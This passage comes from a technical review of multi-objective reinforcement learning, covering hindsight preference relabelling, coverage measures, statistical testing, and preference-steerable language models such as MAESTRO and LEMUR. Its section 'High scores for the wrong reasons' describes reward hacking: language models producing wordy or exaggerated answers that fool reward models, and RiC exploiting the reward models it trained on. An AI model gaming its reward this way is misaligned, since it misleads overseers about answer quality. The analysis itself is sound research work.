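| | Graph, average and maximum | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| | Graph, attention | 12.9 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 6b | Plain | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| | Graph, average and maximum | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| | Graph, attention | 12.7 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 6c | Plain | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| | Graph, average and maximum | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
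| | Graph, attention | 30.2 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

In a revised set of results for 6a, attention pooling similarly raises hypervolume from 3.6 to 14.2 million, while the ordering score falls from 0.86 to 0.67.

The fourfold increase in hypervolume overstates the gain in coverage. Hypervolume multiplies five objectives together, so returns only about 32% higher on each are enough to quadruple it. The fall in the ordering score from 0.86 to 0.67 understates the loss of obedience, because the score rescales correlations from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The average correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.34.

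Even so, the less obedient network could be better for the average user. The invented matching agent has a realised expected utility of 7, and the reversed agent has 3. Suppose a third agent has the same two behaviours with returns 32% higher, but picks the right one for only some weightings. If it chose correctly 58% of the time, it would also average 7, with an ordering score of about 0.58. Users for whom it chose wrongly would still do much worse than with the matching agent.

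The attention network is probably the best choice for an operator who can try many weightings in a simulator and build a lookup table from the results. A user who states one preference and receives one behaviour can't do this, and on these problems each of the three networks gave a dominated result for at least 85% of requests. To find the best network for such users, a tester would need to calculate realised expected utility, which is not one of the benchmark's three measures.

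## The relabelling experiment: finding which preferences an agent stops serving

A preference-conditioned agent must learn to behave well at every weighting, which takes a lot of experience. Hindsight relabelling reuses that experience. When the agent achieves a different trade-off from the one requested, the training program retrains it on that episode as if the achieved trade-off had been the request. Bonin and colleagues found that this often leaves many users worse off, and they proposed a way to measure how many.

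### Why relabelling works for goals

Researchers first used relabelling for agents that learn to reach goals, such as a robot arm sliding a puck to a chosen spot. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored with the net further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. The method has three steps.

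1. The program chooses a goal, lets the agent attempt it, and stores every step of the episode together with that goal.
2. It stores every step again with a goal that the agent did reach, such as the puck's final position, and recalculates the rewards.
3. It trains the agent on a random mixture of both versions.

Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the puck responds to them. In one test, the agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, and the reward changed only when the whole string matched. Training with relabelling raised the longest string the agent could solve from 13 bits to 50.

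Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, say the method assumes that each goal has a success-or-failure reward and that each state achieves exactly one known goal. Under these assumptions, a relabelled episode is always a success at its new goal.

Such a success can still be misleading if it was due to luck. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, consider an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Relabelling records a success wherever the agent lands, so the agent learns to choose this action every time. They prove that relabelling does not cause this bias in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state.

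### Why preferences are different

To relabel a preference, the usual method takes the rewards o that the agent earned, replaces negative values with zero and scales the result to sum to 1:

w′ᵢ = max(oᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(oⱼ, 0).

Rewards of (3, 1) become the preference (0.75, 0.25). The program can score the episode correctly under these weights, but the agent's behaviour may be a poor choice for a user with that preference.

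Suppose a robot earns rewards for speed and for energy saved. Two stored episodes returned (100, 2) and (80, 6), and a new one returns (60, 10). The formula gives the new episode a weight of 0.86 on speed. At that weight its utility is 53, compared with 86 and 69 for the stored episodes. The new episode is the best only for users who put less than a sixth of the weight on speed. Its label is nearly the opposite of the preference it suits because the speed rewards are larger numbers.

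Two papers had already dealt with this problem for general families of rewards. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, warn that assigning each episode to the task on which it earned the most would send most episodes to the easiest task. They correct for how much reward each task offers. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, assign each new episode to the task on which it outscores the largest share of stored episodes. In the robot example, this rule would give speed a weight below a sixth.

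Yang et al. and Basaklar et al. both relabel with random preferences, which avoids having to decide which preference an episode suits. Basaklar et al. do so because a robot asked to save energy falls less often, so its episodes last longer and would otherwise dominate the stored experience.

### Gains in one study and harm in another

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added relabelling to CAPQL, the conditioned method with a bonus for varied actions. They based some labels on the episode's returns and drew others at random from near the requested weights. They varied the share of relabelled data in each training batch from 30% to 70%, and in some settings filtered out labels that fitted the returns badly.

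The experiment used six simulated robots with two objectives each, and training ran for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. Relabelling raised average hypervolume on five robots and average expected utility on four. The largest gain was on the humanoid, where expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling on nine tasks with four algorithms: CAPQL, GPI-PD (which uses generalised policy improvement) and two hybrids that each change one component of CAPQL. They trained for 150,000 steps, usually with 16 seeds. They began by fixing an error in the usual relabelling formula, which gives zero weight to any objective that is always negative, such as energy cost. With the uncorrected formula, 86% to 100% of the labels on four of the tasks put all the weight on one objective or split it evenly, whatever the robot had done.

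Their corrected version rescales each objective to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest before calculating the weights. If speed ranges from 0 to 10 and energy cost from −5 to 0, rewards of (3,−2) become (0.3, 0.6), and the label is (⅓, ⅔) instead of (1,0). Rescaling would also have put all the weight on energy in the earlier example with three episodes.

The study reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference in average expected utility divided by the typical spread between runs:

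d = (mean with relabelling − mean without) / pooled standard deviation.

With CAPQL on the two-objective ant, the correction changed d from −1.41 to +0.04, so the formula had caused all the apparent harm. On the two-legged walker, d was still −2.16 after the correction.

With the corrected labels, relabelling harmed performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, improved it in one and had no clear effect in 16. It harmed performance on the three-objective Hopper under all four algorithms. The worst result was d = −4.03, for GPI-PD on the half-cheetah.

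### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' raw scores are hard to compare, since CAPQL without relabelling scores 2,371 on the two-objective Hopper in one and 178 in the other. Cohen's d allows a rough comparison. The table shows the effect of relabelling on CAPQL's expected utility, with the first column calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Task | Shianifar and colleagues | Bonin and colleagues |
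|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives | +1.24 | −3.48 |
| Walker | +1.09 | −2.16 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Humanoid | +3.79 | +0.12 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | +1.36 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | −0.06 | −0.48 |

The share of relabelled data probably explains much of the gap. Bonin and colleagues varied this share for CAPQL on the two-objective Hopper.

| Share of steps relabelled | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
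| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

The figure for 100% relabelling is also the study's main result for this task. One passage describes storing relabelled copies alongside the originals, but the main results appear to come from replacing every requested preference. Andrychowicz and colleagues always kept the original goals, and Shianifar and colleagues left 30% to 70% of each batch unchanged. The study therefore found harm in 19 settings using a more extreme form of relabelling than either group used.

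This explains why relabelling did no harm in the first study but not why there were gains, since relabelling a quarter or half of the steps made little difference on Hopper. Some of the gains may be luck. Bonin and colleagues calculate that a comparison with four seeds per method can reliably detect only effects of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. With five seeds, only the humanoid's gain is clearly large enough to detect reliably. That gain appeared mostly in the second half of training, after the point where Bonin and colleagues stopped, so their humanoid result doesn't rule it out. Drawing labels from near the requested weights may also have helped.

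### Effective coverage and abandoned preference mass

A fall in expected utility doesn't show whether every user lost a little or some lost a lot. Bonin and colleagues therefore calculate two more measures from the agent's final front, F.

Effective coverage is the number of distinct trade-offs that the front offers, adjusted for how much of the preference space each one serves. Let ρₖ be the share of weightings at which return vector k is the best in the front. Then

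C = exp(−Σₖ ρₖ ln ρₖ).

If two vectors are each best for half the weightings, C is 2. If one of them is best for 99%, C is about 1.06.

Abandoned preference mass is the share of weightings at which the agent's utility falls more than 10% short of what the same algorithm achieves without relabelling. If F₀ is the front without relabelling and U the highest utility available from a front at weights w, then

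APM = share of weightings w for which U_F(w) < 0.9 · U_F₀(w).

The table shows what the two measures would be for various fronts after relabelling, if the front without relabelling were (9,1), (6,6) and (1,9).

| Front after relabelling | Effective coverage | Abandoned preference mass |
|---|---|---|
| (9,1), (6,6), (1,9): no change | 2.95 | 0% |
| (9,1), (1,9): the matching agent | 2 | 10% |
| (6,6): the fixed agent | 1 | 58% |
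| (4.5,0.5), (3,3), (0.5,4.5): all returns halved | 2.95 | 100% |
| (10,10) | 1 | 0% |

Effective coverage is misleading in the last two rows. Halving every return hurts every user but leaves C unchanged, because each vector is still best for the same users. C falls to its minimum when (10,10) replaces the whole front, even though every user is better off.

Both cases have occurred in experiments. When CAPQL trained with relabelling on the two-objective Hopper, its front stayed diverse but lost value everywhere, so its abandoned mass was 100%. When GPI-PD trained on the three-objective Ant, relabelling narrowed the front to a good region and raised expected utility from 108 to 124, but the abandoned mass was 10%, meaning that a tenth of the preference space lost more than 10% of its utility.

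Over the 32 settings with usable fronts, the rank correlation between the effect of relabelling and abandoned mass was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match. Abandoned mass averaged 69% in the harmed settings. The correlation with effective coverage was weaker, at +0.40, where +1 would be perfect. This difference is unsurprising, because abandoned mass and expected utility both measure utility on the same fronts. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned mass redescribes the harm as lost coverage and isn't an independent explanation of it.

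Both measures assume that each user gets the best vector in the front, so they can't distinguish the matching agent from the reversed one. If the tester used realised utility instead, the reversed agent's abandoned mass would rise from 10% to 100%, while the matching agent's would stay at 10%. The formula for abandoned mass also fails when utility is negative, as it can be for users who care mostly about energy use. Since 90% of −10 is −9, an agent that exactly matched a baseline utility of −10 would be counted as abandoning that user.

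### The cause and the repair

According to Bonin and colleagues, relabelling narrows the range of preferences the agent trains on. A hopping robot that keeps falling over earns much the same rewards whatever the user requested, so its episodes all get similar labels, and the network gets little practice at other weightings. They call the result preference coverage collapse, although the front stayed diverse on the two-objective Hopper.

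The researchers' tests of other explanations mostly support this one. Basing each label on the rest of the episode instead of a single step should have helped if noisy labels were the problem, but it recovered only 7% of the loss. The network's prediction errors were also smaller on relabelled data in 34 of 36 settings, so it was learning the new labels well. Falls make the harm worse, since d improved from −2.86 to −0.51 when the researchers let Hopper episodes continue after a fall. But falls can't be the whole cause, because half-cheetah and swimmer episodes never end early and some of the worst results were on those robots.

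The repair is to move each label only part of the way from the requested preference to the achieved one:

w_used = (1 − λ) · w_requested + λ · w_achieved, with λ = 0.25.

If the user requests (0.2, 0.8) and the achieved preference is (1, 0), the new label is (0.4, 0.6). Even if every episode achieved (1, 0), the first weight in the labels would range from 0.25 to 1, whereas full relabelling would always set it to 1.

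With the same λ in every setting, this mixed relabelling met the study's recovery criterion in 16 of the 19 harmed settings and cut their abandoned mass from 69% to 6%. In the other three, the original harm was only about 0.6 standard deviations, which makes the recovered share hard to estimate. As a check, the researchers also tested rejecting the labels with the largest prediction errors, which recovered 62% of the loss on half-cheetah and swimmer, compared with 87% and 117% for mixing.

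In most settings, however, mixed relabelling only brings the agent back to about where it would have been without relabelling. The clearest exception is GPI-PD on Ant, where the benefit grew from 1.03 standard deviations to 2.42. With GPI-PD on a car-driving task, mixed relabelling did harm (−0.66), although full relabelling had not. Developers therefore have little reason to add mixed relabelling without first testing it on their own task.

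Bonin and colleagues limit their claims to simulated robot and car tasks with two or three objectives and to the four algorithms they tested. They didn't test discrete actions, policy sets or more than three objectives. Their corrected formula may still misrepresent some trade-offs. They don't know whether relabelling would harm a method designed to resist collapse, such as the one in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

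### Telling a real effect from luck

Bonin and colleagues' statistical methods would suit most comparisons of multi-objective agents. They ran each seed both with and without relabelling and analysed the differences. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, explains why this helps:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y),

where X and Y are the two scores from the same seed. If some seeds are lucky for both methods, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less than it would between unrelated runs. In reinforcement learning the benefit may be small, because the two runs soon collect different experience.

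Pairing doesn't make up for having few seeds. One of Du's tests flips the signs of the differences at random to see how often chance would produce an average as large as the real one. With three seeds, there are only eight sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25, however large the effect. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625, so getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

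Bonin and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap. A program draws 16 results at random from the 16 paired results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated effects, corrected for bias and skew, form the interval. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true value when there are few seeds, and recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Wider intervals would probably still exclude zero for effects of −2 or −4, but might not for the three harmed settings with effects near −0.6.

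A study that runs many tests will find some effects by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, and Bonin and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Shianifar and colleagues report six p-values for hypervolume without a correction, and four are below 0.05. Under Holm–Bonferroni, the gains on the humanoid, ant and walker remain significant, but the loss on the half-cheetah does not, because its p-value of 0.035 is above its threshold of 0.05/3.

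Bonin and colleagues claim that a change makes no difference only if an equivalence test rules out effects larger than half a standard deviation in either direction, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. When they changed how the replay buffer discards old data on the swimmer task, one variant had an estimated effect of −0.04, but they called the result inconclusive because the interval ran from −0.61 to +0.60. Before claiming harm, they also check that the agent without relabelling learns something on the task, since otherwise there is little performance to lose.

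Finally, they report a hypervolume result only if its direction stays the same under two reference points and two ways of rescaling the returns. Shianifar and colleagues used a single reference point, (−100, −100), for every robot. On the swimmer, relabelling nearly doubled average hypervolume, from 5,400 to 10,400, while expected utility stayed at about 22. A swimmer that never moved would score roughly zero for speed and zero for energy use, which gives a hypervolume of 100 × 100 = 10,000.

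## Language models and other agents trained on learned rewards

In the cases so far, the environment calculated every reward exactly, such as a robot's speed or a city's output. No such formula exists for how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answer is. Developers instead ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

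P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. The language model then trains to write answers that score highly. With several objectives, each usually has its own reward model, and the preference weights combine the scores.

Learned scores make a front harder to interpret. Their zero point is arbitrary, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and adding 100 to every score would fit the human choices equally well. Their spread depends on how consistently people chose, so an objective on which people agree closely will tend to dominate at equal weights. A more serious problem is that testers often draw the front with the same reward models the agent was trained to score well on, so the front can look excellent even if people would find the answers poor.

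### Making a language model adjustable

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed 102 GPU hours to do this for 11 weightings of two objectives, using a fairly small, seven-billion-parameter language model.

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé, Couairon and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains only one model per objective and averages their parameters:

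θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_dθ_d.

A new weighting then needs no further training. But averaging models' parameters does not necessarily average their behaviour. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a × b, setting (a, b) to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) gives identical behaviour, but the average of the two settings is (0, 0), which always outputs zero. Rewarded Soups relies on the models staying similar enough to avoid this problem, which is plausible when they all start from the same pretrained language model.

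Averaging policies can fail elsewhere. Adikari and colleagues averaged two policies for a simulated running robot, one trained for a user who favoured speed and the other for a user who favoured saving energy. Both started from the same parameters. Mixtures of 80:20 in either direction earned about 2,400 by the first user's utility and 1,500 by the second's. An even mixture, which should have been a good compromise, earned only 820 and 498.

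Conditional Language Policy (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them according to the reward weights during training, so it trains the mixtures directly. Wang and colleagues also found that models which read the weights from the prompt were sensitive to the choice of weightings used in training.

Newer methods modify both ideas. Bone Soups averages models that are each trained on an uneven mixture of the rewards, such as 70:30, instead of on a single reward. Panacea builds the preference weights into small adapter layers inside one model. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers labelled with their scores.

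### Training on the preferences served worst

Lee and colleagues compared these methods with their own, MAESTRO, which writes the weights into the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, MAESTRO tries a small batch of weightings in each round and makes those with low payoffs more likely to be picked in later rounds.

The payoff depends on how an answer ranks against the rest of the batch on each objective, which avoids arbitrary units and zero points. But even if a model follows the requested weights perfectly, its payoff varies with them. At full weight on harmlessness, its answer beats nearly all the others on that objective, so the payoff is close to 1. At equal weights, its answer beats about half the others on each objective, so the payoff is about 0.5. The method may therefore push training towards balanced requests even when the model already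 serves them as well as possible.

The main experiment used prompts from BeaverTails, a set of questions that often invite unsafe answers. The table shows results for harmlessness against helpfulness at 11 evenly spaced weightings, averaged over five seeds. The lowest utility is the utility at the worst-scoring weighting.

| Method | Hypervolume | Realised expected utility | Lowest utility | GPU hours |
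|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO was best on every measure and used less than half the training resources of any competing method. It also led clearly when humour replaced harmlessness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. Its front matched or exceeded that of the separately trained models. A model trained for only one weighting has an easier task, so the separate models had probably not reached their best possible performance.

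The lowest utility is a weak measure of how badly the worst-served user fares, because it depends on the reward models' zero points. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score would raise utility most for the users who care most about helpfulness, which could change which user is worst served and how the methods rank. It wouldn't affect maximum utility loss, because the constant cancels when the tester subtracts one utility from another.

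In a third task, summarising Reddit posts, the two objectives were the quality of the summary and its faithfulness to the post. The two reward models' scores were almost independent, so there was little trade-off between the objectives. Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods (0.79) but the highest realised expected utility (0.67). Its utility ranged from −0.62 at its worst weighting to about 2.5 at its best, so it served some users poorly despite its high average. MAESTRO and Bone Soups nearly tied on hypervolume, at 1.48 and 1.47, and MAESTRO came third on realised expected utility.

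The best fixed set of training weightings depends on the objectives. Concentrating on balanced weightings was good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the Pareto front collapsed until more extreme weightings were sampled. As in the relabelling experiment, an agent can lose part of its range because its training covered too few kinds of preference.

Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO what animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. They also gave a trained model two objectives it hadn't trained on, changing only the prompt. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts, so it had learned something general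 about following stated weights.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) includes a similar check. As the weights moved from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), the distribution of the model's reward scores shifted in the intended direction.

### Overshoot and side effects

If a user gives harmlessness 80% of the weight, a tester can't say that an answer overshot the request, because preference weights don't specify a target score. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) made overshoot measurable by asking language models for changes of a given size.

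Their task was rewriting text. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Because the formulas are fixed, errors in a learned scorer can't distort the results. Let z₀ be the scores of the original text, z\* the requested scores and z the scores of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance between z\* and z, which has two components:

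- Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot in the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Orthogonality is the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement. It measures side effects.

Suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.3 to 0.7 and keep its formality at 0.5, but the rewrite scores 0.6 on difficulty and 0.8 on formality. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The unwanted change in formality is 0.3 and the total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

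Chang and colleagues tested the models on 64 texts, with 32 requests per text, each involving three of the four attributes. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median orthogonality of 0.72, the best of any model on a single attempt. Larger models matched the requested amount more accurately than smaller ones but had nearly as many side effects. Llama 3.3 had a larger steering error when asked to make a text more difficult but less formal (0.54) than when asked to increase both (0.40). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

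More detailed prompts improved calibration but left large side effects. Chang and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
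| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1, so the untrained model was hardly better than that on average. It copied the text in 13% of cases. Copying causes no side effects, which helps to explain the untrained model's low orthogonality. Orthogonality, like cosine similarity in the controllability experiment, can therefore look good for a model that doesn't make the requested change.

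Training for the full steering error stopped the copying and cut miscalibration by more than two thirds. Before training, orthogonality was 0.33 for requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions and 0.22 for the easier requests to move them together. Afterwards, both were about 0.32. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to control each attribute separately, because the gap closed mainly through an increase in side effects on the easier requests.

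Side effects also occur with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a learned direction to its internal activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common but largely predictable. They were often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could change a second even though steering the second did not change the first.

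Steering can make a model's text worse. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), one steering method scored 1.11 for expressing the requested concept, but only 0.15 for following the user's instruction and 0.03 for fluency. A model trained from the start to accept such controls scored 1.31, 1.79 and 0.97 on the same measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests language quality, general ability and safety alongside the requested change. The same tests would suit models that take preference weights, since a front for harmlessness and helpfulness won't show a loss of mathematical ability.

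### High scores for the wrong reasons

Training can also exploit mistakes in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poor. A reward model that accurately predicts human choices on held-out pairs of answers can still be exploited, because training pushes the language model towards unusual answers that those pairs may not include.

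No measure calculated from the reward models' scores alone can detect that an agent is exploiting those models. Suppose the invented matching agent gets part of each score of 9 by exploiting the reward models, and people would give it only 5. Its measured front would still be (9,1) and (1,9), with a realised expected utility of 7. Using people's scores, its expected utility would be 4, which is worse than the fixed agent's 6 if the fixed agent's scores are accurate.

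Having several reward models may help. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues that a poor answer is less likely to score well on several attributes at once than on one. However, multi-objective reward models often judge answers less accurately than single-objective ones, which can learn from larger datasets. The protection presumably also weakens near the ends of the preference space, where one objective has nearly all the weight.

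The humour objective in Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that a score can measure something other than what its name suggests. The reward came from a classifier of humorous text, and they note that it favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. The prompt accordingly defined humour as being brief, asking quick questions and adding playful asides. The front between humour and helpfulness may therefore be largely a trade-off between short and long answers.

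To test for exploitation, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that none of the methods had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on quirks of one pair of reward models. RiC's front collapsed, apparently because RiC had learned to satisfy the particular reward models it trained with.

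It's weaker evidence that people would agree with the scores, since different reward models can share the same mistakes. For example, several harmlessness models might all give high scores to MAESTRO's refusal to discuss hunting, while a person who wanted a harmless answer might still prefer the one that mentioned licences and local laws. All of Lee and colleagues' main comparisons rely on reward models, so they don't show whether people would agree. A useful test would be to show people pairs of answers written under different weights and ask them which is more harmless and which is more helpful.

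Another option is to use tasks with known correct answers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) makes the reward model adjustable by giving it examples that favour answering or refusing. As the share of examples that favoured answering rose from 0 to 1, the model became more accurate on questions it should answer and less accurate on those it should refuse. This front measures accuracy against fixed labels, so a good result is harder to fake. However, it describes the reward model, and a language model trained on the reward model's scores might still exploit them.

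### LEMUR: checking learned objectives against the truth

Simulated robots allow better testing, because the experimenter can hide the true rewards during training and check the agent against them afterwards. Adikari and colleagues did this with LEMUR, which learns a separate reward model for each of several "teachers" with conflicting preferences.

LEMUR first explores without reward to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of short clips, usually 50 steps long, and LEMUR fits a reward model to that teacher's choices. MORL/D, the population method from the generalisation benchmark, trains six policies on the learned rewards. LEMUR regularly collects more comparisons, updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards for all stored experience.

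In the main experiments, the teachers were programs that chose according to the true rewards. The next table compares LEMUR with PbMORL, an earlier method that pools all the teachers' choices into one reward model. The correlations measure how closely the learned rewards' ranking of individual moments matches the true rewards' ranking.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Correlation, LEMUR | Correlation, PbMORL |
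|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.67 million | 2.27 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Half-cheetah | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Closing a drawer | 2.40 million | 3.03 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

On Hopper, LEMUR learned much more accurate rewards and found a much better front. On the drawer task, its rewards were again more accurate but its average hypervolume was lower, though results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

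Accurate rewards aren't enough to produce a good front. On Hopper, a third method, FPbRL, ranked whole policies slightly more accurately than LEMUR (Kendall correlations of 0.93 versus 0.91), but its hypervolume was only 0.07 million. FPbRL trains a single policy to be fair to both teachers, so it doesn't produce a range of trade-offs.

Adikari and colleagues also report that LEMUR came closest to an agent trained on the true rewards for both teachers at once. The scoring doesn't quite show this, because they took the best result for each teacher from any of the six policies over recent episodes, so the two teachers' scores could come from different policies. Methods with six policies also have more chances of a lucky episode than those with one.

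A separate test on the half-cheetah is more informative about compromise. Each policy's score gave two thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher and one third to the other. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 and PbMORL's scored 3,313. LEMUR also kept more than 90% of the true-reward agent's performance when one teacher put 0.9 of the weight on speed and the other 0.9 on saving energy.

Real people would be harder to learn from than the programmed teachers, which answered each question under a slightly different set of weights that LEMUR knew exactly. A person can't judge a clip as someone who cares 57% about speed. A version of LEMUR that wasn't given these weights still learned good compromises, but its results were somewhat lower and more variable. In a small test with human teachers, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, one favouring speed and the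 other calm movement. A policy trained only on the first person's choices took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch. The test shows that human feedback can produce different styles, but it couldn't measure how accurately the policies matched what each person wanted, because there was no true reward to compare them with.

### What a single judge's comparisons can reveal

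LEMUR receives each choice labeled with the teacher who made it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, studied what an agent can learn from one person who considers all the objectives together. The person can prefer either option, call them equal or call them incomparable. Incomparable pairs are informative because they suggest that the objectives conflict, but many methods discard them.

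Let δᵢ be the first option's advantage on objective i, and δ̄ the average advantage. Each possible response has a score:

- first option better: ½ Σᵢ δᵢ
- second option better: −½ Σᵢ δᵢ
- equal: α
- incomparable: β + γ√(Σᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²)

The probability of each response is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable. An option that is much better on one objective and much worse on another has a small total advantage but a large spread, so the most likely response is "incomparable".

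The responses depend only on the total and the spread of the advantages. With three objectives, advantages of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a total of 3 and the same spread, so a person would respond to them in the same way, even though one option is at least as good on every objective in the first case and the objectives conflict in the second. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the same responses perfectly, however many comparisons the person makes.

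With two objectives, we can infer the rewards from the responses except for two details. One is which reward belongs to which objective. A developer who swapped the labels would turn a well-trained conditioned policy into the hypothetical reversed agent, but should be able to spot the mistake by watching the policy at one extreme weighting.

The other is the size of the conflict between the objectives. The responses can't determine γ, so the developer has to choose a value for it. If the chosen value is twice the true one, the learned objectives are more alike than the real ones. A user who enters (1, 0) then gets the best policy for true weights of (0.75, 0.25), and users can't get the policies at the ends of the front whatever weights they enter. Every policy the agent finds is still the best one for some user, so a tester who looked only for dominated policies would miss the problem.

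With three objectives, Drago and colleagues can guarantee that the policies are on the true front only for fairly balanced weights, within a distance of 0.41 from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Putting all the weight on one objective gives a distance of 0.82. The guarantee always holds for equal weights, because the sum of the objectives can be learned from the responses.

They illustrated this on a 5-by-5 grid with 5,000 simulated comparisons. With two objectives, reaching a target square and staying in the top row, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones apart from an added constant. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty showed up in the other two learned rewards, and the reward for the top row also became positive at the target. The simulated person answered using the same formula the learner assumed, so the example can't show whether real people use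 "incomparable" this way.
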